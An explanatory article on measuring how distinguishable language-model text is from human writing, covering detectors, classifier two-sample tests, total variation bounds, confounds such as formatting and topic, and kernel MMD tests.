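# Detectability of machine-generated text as a measure of distance from human writing

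## What does it mean for machine text to be distinguishable from human text?

Machine-generated text is text written by a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is distinguishable from human text if some procedure can sort a mixture of the two more accurately than guessing. The procedure may be a careful reader, a statistical test or a detector, which is a fixed program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. By late 2026, the best detectors make few mistakes on texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a written prompt. Each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini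 flagged one.

Teachers and editors use detectors to catch undeclared use of AI, but a detector can also measure how far a model's writing is from human writing. If a detector separates a model's texts from people's texts, then the model and the people produce texts with different probabilities, and the detector's success rate sets a lower limit on how different those probabilities are. A detector's failure does not show that the probabilities are similar, because the detector may be poor.

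The distance between machine and human text matters for AI safety because some safety proposals rely on a system acting as people would. People have long experience of what other people do, good and bad, so a system that imitated them faithfully should be less surprising. Detectability is evidence about how faithful the imitation is. If a detector can reliably tell a system's text from human text, the imitation is imperfect. The system may use certain words more often than people do, or it may be prone to do things no person would do, and the detector's success rate alone does not show which.

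### Language models as distributions over texts

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given any run of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "The study found that", might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. To produce text, the program samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It appends that token and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a special token that marks the end.

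Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole text. For a text made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1}).$$

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts. Nobody could list the probability of every text, but anyone with access to the model can sample from it as often as they like, and most measurements need only samples.

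Users can change the distribution when sampling, usually by setting a number T called the temperature. The program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, and the text grows more predictable. Above 1 the probabilities become more even, so unlikely tokens appear more often. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens altogether.

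Even a model that had learned its source perfectly would produce text that differs from that source when sampled at a temperature other than 1. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) constructs this case with an artificial language simple enough to compute every next-token probability. Applying such a temperature to the true probabilities produces a different language without any learning error. A measured distance therefore always describes a model together with its prompt and sampling settings.

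### Base models and post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly web pages, with books, code and academic papers added. Training pulls the model's probabilities towards those of the collection, so a base model is an attempt to copy the distribution of existing writing. It does little except continue text. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the 2009 calendar, rather like text scraped from a web page.

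Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, learned from roughly 13,000 such examples written by people. According to Barolo, modern systems often use millions of examples, including machine-written ones. Given the same words about 2006, the post-trained model Tülu 3 405B gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

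In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several whole responses to one prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score, and then adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This procedure does not favour a response for being what a person would have written. Raters may well prefer an answer that is more patient and more neatly laid out than anything a person would take the time to write.

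Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A base model and its post-trained version have to count as separate sources because their text can be flagged at very different rates. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* that the detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of base-model continuations as AI-generated and 98.5% of post-trained ones, when both continued the same human-written openings.

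### Which human text?

Human writing has no single distribution to compare with a model's. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes human and machine writing as two lotteries over all possible essays, then criticizes that description. A proof, a schoolchild's exam answer and a much-revised novel do not come from one stable lottery, and machine output also varies with the model, its version and the prompt. Every measurement therefore compares a particular model, prompted in a particular way, with a human collection that somebody chose.

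Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, show how much the choice matters. They took five collections of English texts and had seven openly available models write counterparts from a description of each text (a title, a summary, a note on the speakers), not its opening words. They counted 67 grammatical features in every text, such as past-tense verbs and nouns built from verbs, and trained a simple classifier to tell human from machine text by those counts alone, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

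| Human collection | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcribed conversation | 98.8% |
| BBC news | 95.4% |
| Introductions to research papers | 95.1% |
| Amateur fiction | 92.3% |
| wikiHow instructions | 92.0% |
| All five pooled | 88.1% |

With the same models and method, the classifier mislabels about one text in 80 for conversation and one in 12 for wikiHow. Its accuracy is lower still when all five kinds of writing are pooled, but that drop may reflect the classifier more than the texts, because a single linear boundary has to serve all five. Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and wikiHow articles, so it makes little sense to ask which model writes most like a person without specifying the kind of writing.

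Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, compared the grammar of 12 New York Times writers with that of news text from six 2023 models. The writers differed from one another more than a writer differed from a model. As a group, though, the human texts were syntactically distinct from the models' texts, which closely resembled one another. A model's writing can be close to the human average but vary less than human writing does.

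One person's writing can also be distinguished from another's. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. This works mainly for people whose writing was probably plentiful in the model's training data. Still, the result means that being distinguishable does not by itself make a text unlike human writing.

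Sometimes the choice of human writers hardly affects the comparison with machine text. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) gave the same essay question to 240 people at four levels of education, half of them native speakers of English. They found no significant difference in variety of vocabulary among the eight groups, although with 30 writers in each they could have missed a small one. The four ChatGPT models differed from every group on five of the six measures.

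The date of the human texts now matters, because a good deal of recent text comes from language models. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, takes the distribution that a model learns to be that of all text on Earth at this moment, which includes the output of earlier models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from nearly none before 2022. Recent web text is therefore not a safe sample of human writing, and Nieth and colleagues used only texts from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

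A detector might react to the dates and events in old texts rather than to the writing. Desai and colleagues tested this by changing every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. For three leading models, at most four of the 190 verdicts changed, no more than when the same prompt was run twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 30 of its verdicts on whether a person or a machine had supplied the ideas.

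### One text, two collections, and the size of a difference

The question "Who wrote this text?" concerns a single document. Schnell warns against moving carelessly from "this resembles machine text" to "a machine produced it", and from there to a claim about what a particular student did. Each step needs a different kind of evidence, and the last needs evidence from outside the text.

Comparing two collections of documents can show with confidence whether their distributions differ, even when no single document can be classified with confidence. Similarly, a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time leave little doubt that it is biased, although one toss reveals almost nothing. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) relies on this by comparing the average detector score of posts in Reddit communities before and after ChatGPT appeared,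 without labeling individual posts. A two-sample test is a formal procedure for deciding whether two collections came from the same distribution.

With enough text, a two-sample test will detect differences too small to matter, so a positive result doesn't measure how large the difference is. Measuring that requires a distance, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The distance most closely tied to detection is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event.

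A distance between machine and human text also needs a baseline, since two samples of human writing never match exactly. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales the gap between model and human text by the variation between consecutive passages of human text. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples from the same human collection and measured the distance between them. All seven models, in all five kinds of writing, were further from the human texts than these samples were from each other.

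### Error rates and AUROC

Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the user picks. The true-positive rate is the share of machine texts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a detector gives five human texts scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and five machine texts scores of 50, 60, 80, 90 and 95. If it flags every text that scores above a threshold of 55, it flags four of the five machine texts (a true-positive rate of 80%) and one of the five human texts (a false-positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 75 reduces the false-positive rate to 0%, but it also reduces the true-positive rate to 60%.

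The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. The ten texts form 25 pairs of one machine and one human text. The machine text scores higher in all but two pairs, those that match the human text scoring 70 with the machine texts scoring 50 and 60, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

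None of these figures is the probability that a flagged text came from a machine, which also depends on the proportion of texts that are machine-written. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, applied to 10,000 essays of which 100 are machine-written. It flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written. If half of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, that share would be 95%. The true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same when the mix changes, so they are the useful figures for measuring how far apart two sources are.

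Detection results depend on the detector and on both sets of texts. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100% for different detectors on the same set of human academic texts from 2018 to 2022. The choice of human texts can matter just as much. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English test essays by non-native speakers. Another group built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test, and reported near-perfect separation and no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers.

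A new model can also lower the true-positive rate. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that shortly after OpenAI released GPT 5.4, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of that model's research abstracts as fully human, though it made no mistakes on the human abstracts. A new version of Pangram in May 2026 was significantly more accurate on GPT 5.4.

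## How does a classifier's accuracy measure distance?

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two collections of text came from the same distribution. The tester trains a classifier to tell the collections apart using part of each, then measures its accuracy on the rest. Jerome Friedman introduced the approach in 2003. Lopez-Paz and Oquab worked out many of its properties in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) and used it to judge computer-generated images.

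### The test step by step

For human and machine text, the test goes as follows:

1. Pool equal numbers of human and machine texts.
2. Label each text with its source.
3. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a test set.
4. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
5. Run the classifier on the test set and count the share of texts it labels correctly.
6. Compare that share with 50%, the score expected from guessing.

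Any classifier can be used, from a simple formula applied to word counts to a language model retrained for the task. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained new classifiers on social media replies. The classifier must be tested on texts it wasn't trained on, because a flexible classifier can memorize its training texts and score perfectly on them even when the labels are random.

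If the two distributions are identical, a text contains no information about its label, and every verdict on a test text is like a coin toss. With n test texts, the accuracy a is then approximately normally distributed with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). Its standard deviation is 1/(2√n), so the number of standard deviations between the observed accuracy and chance is

$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\,\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

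Suppose a classifier labels 220 of 400 test texts correctly, an accuracy of 55%. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so z = 2. Guessing would do this well only about 2% of the time, so the result is fair evidence that the machine and human texts differ. An accuracy of 85% on the same texts gives z = 14, which is too high for luck to be a serious explanation.

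A small test set can easily miss a weak difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. By that formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% gives a result significant at the usual 5% level about 64% of the time with 400 test texts and about 94% of the time with 1,000. Moving texts from the training set to the test set makes the measurement more precise but leaves less data to train the classifier.

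The normal curve is an approximation. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review of such tests, describes testing accuracy against chance as simple but without guarantees for finite samples. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, replace the approximation with a simulation. They shuffle the labels at random, retrain the classifier, record its accuracy, and repeat this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which accuracy is at least as high as with the real labels. The test works with any classifier, and even with accuracy measured on the training texts, because memorization raises accuracy on the shuffled labels too. Retraining this many times takes very little computation for a simple classifier but a lot for a large language model.

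### From accuracy to total variation distance

The z-score is not a distance, since it grows with the number of test texts even if the sources stay the same. Accuracy does not grow in this way, and it has an exact relation to total variation distance (TV). Write H(A) for the probability that a human text falls in some set of texts A, and M(A) for the probability that a machine text does. TV is the largest gap between the two over all possible sets:

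$$\mathrm{TV}(H,M) = \max_A \,\lvert M(A) - H(A)\rvert.$$

Take two imaginary sources that write only one word at a time, chosen from three.

| Word | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| use | 60% | 30% |
| employ | 30% | 30% |
| utilize | 10% | 40% |

The largest gap for any word or combination of words is 30 percentage points, for either "utilize" or "use" alone, so TV is 0.3. That means 30% of the person's choices would have to change from "use" to "utilize" to match the model's. Michel and Näf (2020) point out in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* that TV can always be read as the fraction of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

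The best classifier for these sources labels "utilize" as the model's and "use" as the person's, and it can assign "employ" to either. If it assigns "employ" to the person, it correctly labels 40% of the model's words and 90% of the person's. The average of those two figures, called balanced accuracy, is 65%, or 1/2 + 0.3/2. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when there are equal numbers of human and machine texts.

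The same relation holds for whole texts. Any classifier divides all possible texts into a set A that it flags as machine-written and a remainder that it does not. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is M(A) and its false-positive rate (FPR) is H(A). The difference between the two rates is therefore one of the gaps that TV is the largest of:

$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = M(A) - H(A) \le \mathrm{TV}.$$

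Balanced accuracy averages the true-positive rate with the share of human texts labeled correctly, which is 1 − FPR. So

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV},$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 2a - 1.$$

A classifier reaches the limit if it flags exactly those texts that the model is more likely to produce than people are. Nobody can build that classifier for real writing, because nobody knows the probabilities of human texts. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bound from an imperfect classifier falls short of the true TV by twice the classifier's excess error. If the best possible accuracy were 90% and the trained classifier reached 85%, the bound would be 0.70 and the true distance 0.80.

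In the example with 400 test texts, 55% accuracy gives an estimated lower bound of 0.10 and 85% gives 0.70. Because both estimates carry sampling error, Michel and Näf subtract a margin that keeps the probability of exceeding the true TV at a small, chosen level. With 200 texts from each source, equal accuracy on both, and a 5% risk of overstatement, the bounds fall to about 0.02 and 0.64. The 55% result is therefore good evidence that the sources differ, but very weak evidence of how much.

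A ready-made detector gives a lower bound on TV in the same way, and because it needs no training here, every text can be used for testing. In the comparison with Gemini, Pangram 4.1 flagged 97% of machine texts and none of the 9,687 human texts, so the TV between those two collections is at least about 0.97. Subtracting one flag rate from the other works for any two sources, including two models. In the comparison by Anand and colleagues, Pangram flagged 98.5% of post-trained continuations and 9.2% of base-model ones, which gives a lower bound of about 0.89. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, which gives about 0.82. The two results are compatible because both are lower bounds, and Pangram's is more informative because it is higher.

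AUROC cannot replace accuracy in the formula 2a − 1, because the result can overstate the bound. In the earlier example with five human and five machine scores, the AUROC was 0.92, which would give 0.84. But the best threshold, anywhere between 40 and 50, flags all five machine texts and one human text. Its accuracy is therefore 0.90, which gives a bound of only 0.80.

### Why a failed test shows little

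High accuracy on new texts shows, up to sampling error, that the distributions of human and machine-generated text differ. Accuracy near 50% may mean that the distributions are close, or that the classifier was too simple, had too little training text, or used the wrong threshold.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov give an example of a classifier that is too simple to detect a difference between two groups. They simulated groups in which each of three measurements had the same distribution, but the measurements were correlated in only one group. A logistic regression that weighed each measurement separately could not tell the groups apart. The same method succeeded when they added products of pairs of measurements. Similarly, no classifier based on separate word counts could detect a language model that uses every word as often as people do but combines the words differently.

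A classifier that draws a single straight boundary through the features may well miss differences in spread too, if the averages match. Yet *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* counts one such difference, continuations that are markedly more uniform than human ones, as a failure to simulate human language.

The choice of threshold can hide a rare difference. Michel and Näf simulated two sources that were identical except that one drew from a different distribution 1% of the time. They trained a classifier and tested it on 10,000 samples from each source. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 4,850 samples from the contaminated source and 4,879 from the clean one, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.65. At a threshold of 0.7, it flagged 75 and 13, with a p-value of 0.0009. Trying many thresholds and reporting the best result would exaggerate the evidence, so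 they also constructed a bound that accounts for the search over thresholds.

The example also shows that TV does not measure how strange the rare samples are. In that simulation, the distance cannot exceed 0.01 whatever those samples contain. A model that writes exactly as people do in 99 texts out of 100 and does something alarming in the other would have the same TV distance from human writing as a model that uses an odd adverb just as rarely.

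Classification is also an indirect way to test whether two sources differ, because the classifier has to find the boundary between them when only a yes or no is needed. For two bell-shaped distributions with different means, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) found in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* that the power of the classifier test improves with more data at the best possible rate, but may be worse than that of a direct test by a constant factor. Direct tests, such as those based on maximum mean discrepancy, may therefore need fewer texts to detect some differences.

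### Differences that do not come from the writing

The bound on TV applies to the files the classifier receives. If those files differ because of how they were collected, the bound is still correct, but we can learn little from it about writing. Such an unwanted difference is called a confound.

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) reports large formatting differences between human and machine text in three widely used collections of research abstracts. The human abstracts came from arXiv, a repository of research papers, and most still had the line breaks of their source files, with a typical line of 76 characters in the older collections. Most of the machine abstracts there came from the models' programming interfaces without line breaks. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, against about 2% of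 the machine ones. On one of them, the rule "if there is a double space, a person wrote it" is 99% accurate. That implies a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.98 between the human and machine files, even if their words were indistinguishable.

Four formatting features (line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) alone gave an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.997 on the three collections. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, with no access to the words. Its macro-F1 was between 0.95 and 0.997 on the original files and about 0.73 to 0.75 after they gave all the texts the same formatting. (Macro-F1 is usually close to accuracy when the two groups are the same size.) So a real but much smaller difference remained, at least by these features.

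They then trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on the unaltered files. It scored at least 0.995 on new texts from the same collection. On four other collections without the formatting difference, it put every text in the same class, which is no better than guessing. Training on texts with uniform formatting raised its average score on those four from 0.33 to 0.65. A similar model, DeBERTa, scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv collections, because its tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces before the model receives the text. Scores on the same files can therefore be almost perfect or only moderate, depending on how the classifier's tokenizer handles whitespace.

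If a model tends to add headings and bold type, that formatting is part of its output rather than a confound, and someone measuring the output as users see it should leave it in. *SV-Detect* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only surface cues, such as punctuation, Markdown formatting, stock phrases and length, reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on one detection benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. Some of those cues probably come from how the models write, and others may come from how the human texts were stored, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

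Lopez-Paz and Oquab found a related problem with images. Classifiers working directly on pixels could separate generated pictures from photographs almost perfectly, whether the pictures looked good or bad, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. The difference was real, but a test with near-perfect accuracy for every generator is useless for ranking them. They reran the tests on features from a network trained to recognize natural images, and the accuracy then varied between generators.

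Topic can separate two collections just as well as authorship can. In another experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab used papers from a machine-learning conference between 1988 and 2015, all written by people. With 149 test papers, their classifier test detected a difference between papers on learning theory and papers on deep learning in practically all of 500 trials, but in only 0.2% of trials when both samples contained papers on Bayesian inference. If the human texts in a study were about cooking and the machine texts about law, a classifier would succeed without learning anything about how models write.

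Matched prompts deal with this problem by having both sources write on the same subjects. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used openings from human texts. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the models received 500 words of a text and had to write the next 500 in the same style. The shared openings in Anand and colleagues' study serve the same purpose. When both sources get the same prompts, the TV between the two sets of prompt-and-text pairs equals the average, over prompts, of the TV between human and machine responses to each prompt. A classifier that sees only the responses still gives a lower bound on that average.

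The measured distance depends on the kind of prompt. An opening of several hundred words shows the model how the writer writes, while a title gives it only a subject. For a similar reason, Voznyuk and Grabovoy left out machine texts made by rewriting human ones, which tend to be closer to human writing than texts written from scratch. A distance measured with long openings reflects how well a model continues human writing, and it may understate how different its writing is when it starts from nothing.

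Researchers need to control for length separately. In two of the ten collections that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined, length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.78. Anand and colleagues kept only machine continuations whose length in characters was within 20% of the human continuation's. This removes length as an easy cue, but it also hides any tendency of the model to write too much, which is part of how it differs from a person. Researchers who want to measure this difference as well as the others can report the lengths separately.

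A classifier can identify a text's source from its last few characters if only one of the two collections contains texts that stop mid-sentence. Machine texts can end this way because programs usually cap the number of tokens a model may produce, and human excerpts can when they are cut to a fixed length. Applying the same rule to both collections, such as cutting every text at the last complete sentence before a set length, removes most of the problem.

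If nearly identical texts appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score higher by remembering them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found many near-duplicates in some collections, but keeping each group of duplicates in the same set lowered the scores by only about 0.005. The two texts in a matched pair should also stay in the same set. Separating them would tend to lower accuracy, because a classifier that had memorized the subject of a human training text would often label its machine partner human. A permutation test on matched pairs should swap labels only within each pair, a variant that Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov describe for data that come in blocks.

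Filtering the texts can also change the measured distance. Anand and colleagues used a judge model to help filter degenerate text out of the base models' continuations before running the detectors. This was a sensible way to make the comparison with post-trained models fair, but it means that Pangram's 9.2% applies to selected base-model text. A raw sample from the same models might be easier to tell from human writing.

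## What do kernel tests show that classifiers do not?

A kernel test compares human and machine texts by measuring how similar they are to one another, instead of counting a classifier's mistakes. Unlike a classifier's accuracy, it also shows whether one source's texts are more alike than the other's.

A kernel is a function that takes two texts and returns a similarity score. Most kernel tests for language start by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts tend to get similar lists. The widely used Gaussian kernel turns the distance d between two embeddings into the score exp(−d²/2σ²). Identical embeddings score 1, embeddings σ apart score 0.61, and embeddings 3σ apart score 0.01. The tester chooses σ, which sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar.

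### Maximum mean discrepancy by hand

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built a test on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the mean similarity within the human collection, plus the mean similarity within the machine collection, minus twice the mean similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(h,h')] + \mathbb{E}[k(m,m')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h,m)].$$

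Here h and h′ are independent human texts, and m and m′ are independent machine texts. If both sources have the same distribution, the three means are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose a kernel gives these scores to three human texts (H1 to H3) and three machine texts (M1 to M3):

| | H2 | H3 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| H2 | | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
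| H3 | | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| M1 | | | | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| M2 | | | | | 0.6 |

The mean similarity is 0.4 among the human texts, 0.7 among the machine texts and 0.3 between the two groups. The estimate of the squared MMD is therefore 0.4 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.5. It leaves out each text's similarity to itself, because including it would bias the result upwards (to 0.8 here). The estimate is right on average, but it can be negative when the groups are close.

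In this example, the machine texts resemble one another more than the human texts do. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports the same pattern in real embeddings, with an average distance of 0.30 among machine texts, 0.47 among human texts and 1.60 between the two groups.

### The permutation test

To check whether 0.5 could be due to chance, the tester can run the same permutation test as for a classifier, with the squared MMD in place of accuracy. Six texts can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. The true division gives 0.5, and the other nine give values from −0.28 to 0.06, so the p-value is 1/10. With three texts per group, the p-value can't be any lower, however different the sources are. With four per group, the lowest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. For larger collections, a program tries a random sample of the possible divisions, often about a thousand.

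A kernel test reuses the same table of similarities each time the labels are shuffled, so it avoids the retraining that makes permutation tests of large classifiers computationally intensive. If the sources are identical, the labels are interchangeable. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this interchangeability controls the rate of false alarms exactly, even with few texts.

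No test, kernel-based or not, is guaranteed to find every difference at a fixed sample size. An example from Gretton and colleagues, adapted here to essays, is a source that only picks at random from an archive of 10,000 human essays. A tester who draws 100 will see no repeats about 60% of the time, and will then have an ordinary sample of human essays. Yet the total variation distance (TV) between this source and human writing is close to 1, because people can write vastly more essays than the archive holds.

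### Reading an MMD value

Unlike an accuracy, a squared MMD of 0.5 has no direct reading as an error rate.

The simplest kernel, which scores identical texts 1 and all other pairs 0, illustrates the difference. Gretton and colleagues show that with this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences in probability. In the earlier example of a person and a model choosing among "use", "employ" and "utilize", that sum is 0.3² + 0² + 0.3² = 0.18, and TV is 0.3. If the same change is spread over 60 words, so that 30 lose one percentage point each and 30 gain one, TV is still 0.3 and the best classifier is still right 65% of the time, but the squared MMD falls to 0.006.

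MMD does imply a lower bound on TV if the kernel's scores lie between 0 and 1. The two distributions share all but a fraction TV of their probability. The squared MMD equals TV² times the squared MMD between the parts they do not share, which is at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. So

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge \sqrt{\mathrm{MMD}^2/2}.$$

The bound is exact for the three words (0.3) and weak for the sixty (about 0.05).

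*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that values from different kernels are not comparable either, and compares kernels by the power of their tests instead. Even with a single kernel, equal values can be misleading. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of distributions with the same MMD, using points in 30 dimensions rather than texts. They found that 50 samples gave stronger evidence of a difference when the points within each distribution were more alike. For a kernel with a maximum score of 1, they divide the squared MMD by 4 minus the two within-collection means. The six texts above would get 0.5/(4 − 0.4 − 0.7), or 0.17.

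Zhou and colleagues use this rescaled distance to test whether two collections are further apart than a chosen tolerance. For human and machine text, the tolerance could be the distance between two human collections. Shuffling labels does not give a valid threshold, because two collections within the tolerance may still differ, so Zhou and colleagues derive the threshold from a normal approximation.

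A kernel test also helps somewhat to interpret a difference. For any text, the tester can take its mean similarity to the human texts and subtract its mean similarity to the machine texts. Gretton and colleagues call this the witness function. A text that averages 0.2 with the human texts and 0.6 with the machine texts scores −0.4, and sorting texts by this score puts the most typical examples of each collection at opposite ends. Someone still has to read them and work out what they have in common. A classifier that uses word counts or grammatical features is easier to interpret, because each of its weights belongs to a named feature.

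The differences a kernel test can detect depend on the embedding. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. But different texts can have the same embedding, for instance if they differ only in line breaks and the network discards those. If the embedding mostly reflects topic, the MMD mostly measures differences in topic.

### Kernels trained for the test

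A classifier can learn which features separate the collections, while a fixed kernel has to make do with the similarities it starts with. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train the kernel as well. Their deep kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \varepsilon\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where φ is a neural network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on its output and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original input. The number ε, between 0 and 1, keeps some influence for differences that φ discards.

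Liu and colleagues train the network to maximize the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, a ratio that approximately determines the test's power in large samples. Maximizing MMD alone would not work well, because multiplying every similarity by ten raises MMD without improving the test. They train on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest.

They also proved that the accuracy test is itself a kernel test. Its kernel equals 1/4 if the classifier labels both texts in a pair human, and 0 otherwise. The resulting MMD is |a − 1/2|, where a is the accuracy. This kernel doesn't distinguish a text just over the classifier's boundary from one far beyond it, and losing that information reduces the test's power.

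One experiment compared real images of handwritten digits with generated ones. With 400 images from each source, the deep kernel detected the difference in 99.6% of trials, the accuracy test in 64.6%, and a test that compared the classifier's average scores in 70.6%. With 600 images, the accuracy test also detected the difference in every trial. On particle-physics data with 3,000 samples, the deep kernel detected the difference only slightly more often than the average-score test (40.3% against 39.9%). A trained kernel can therefore need much less data, but how much less depends on the problem.

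### When the machine texts come from several models

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that deep kernels train poorly when the machine collection mixes several models. The training objective includes the mean similarity within the machine collection, so training pushes the kernel to rate all those texts as alike, even when they come from models with different styles. This also disturbs the similarities among the human texts. MMD rises during training, but its variance also rises sharply, which makes the test unreliable.

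Their solution was to drop that term and train the kernel to maximize

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[k(h,h')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h,m)]}{\sigma},$$

where σ is again the standard deviation that goes with the estimate of the numerator. This pulls the human texts together and pushes the machine texts away from them, but the machine texts can stay scattered. For the test itself they went back to the full MMD, which is zero when the sources match.

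They treated each paragraph as a small collection of sentences and tested it against human sentences from HC3, a set of answers by people and ChatGPT. With 1,000 training paragraphs, the tests detected machine text at these rates:

| Machine texts | Classifier accuracy | Classifier average score | Deep kernel | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60.3% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
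| ChatGPT, small GPT-Neo | 34.5% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 85.3% |
| ChatGPT, two GPT-2 models | 25.0% | 56.2% | 62.3% | 79.9% |

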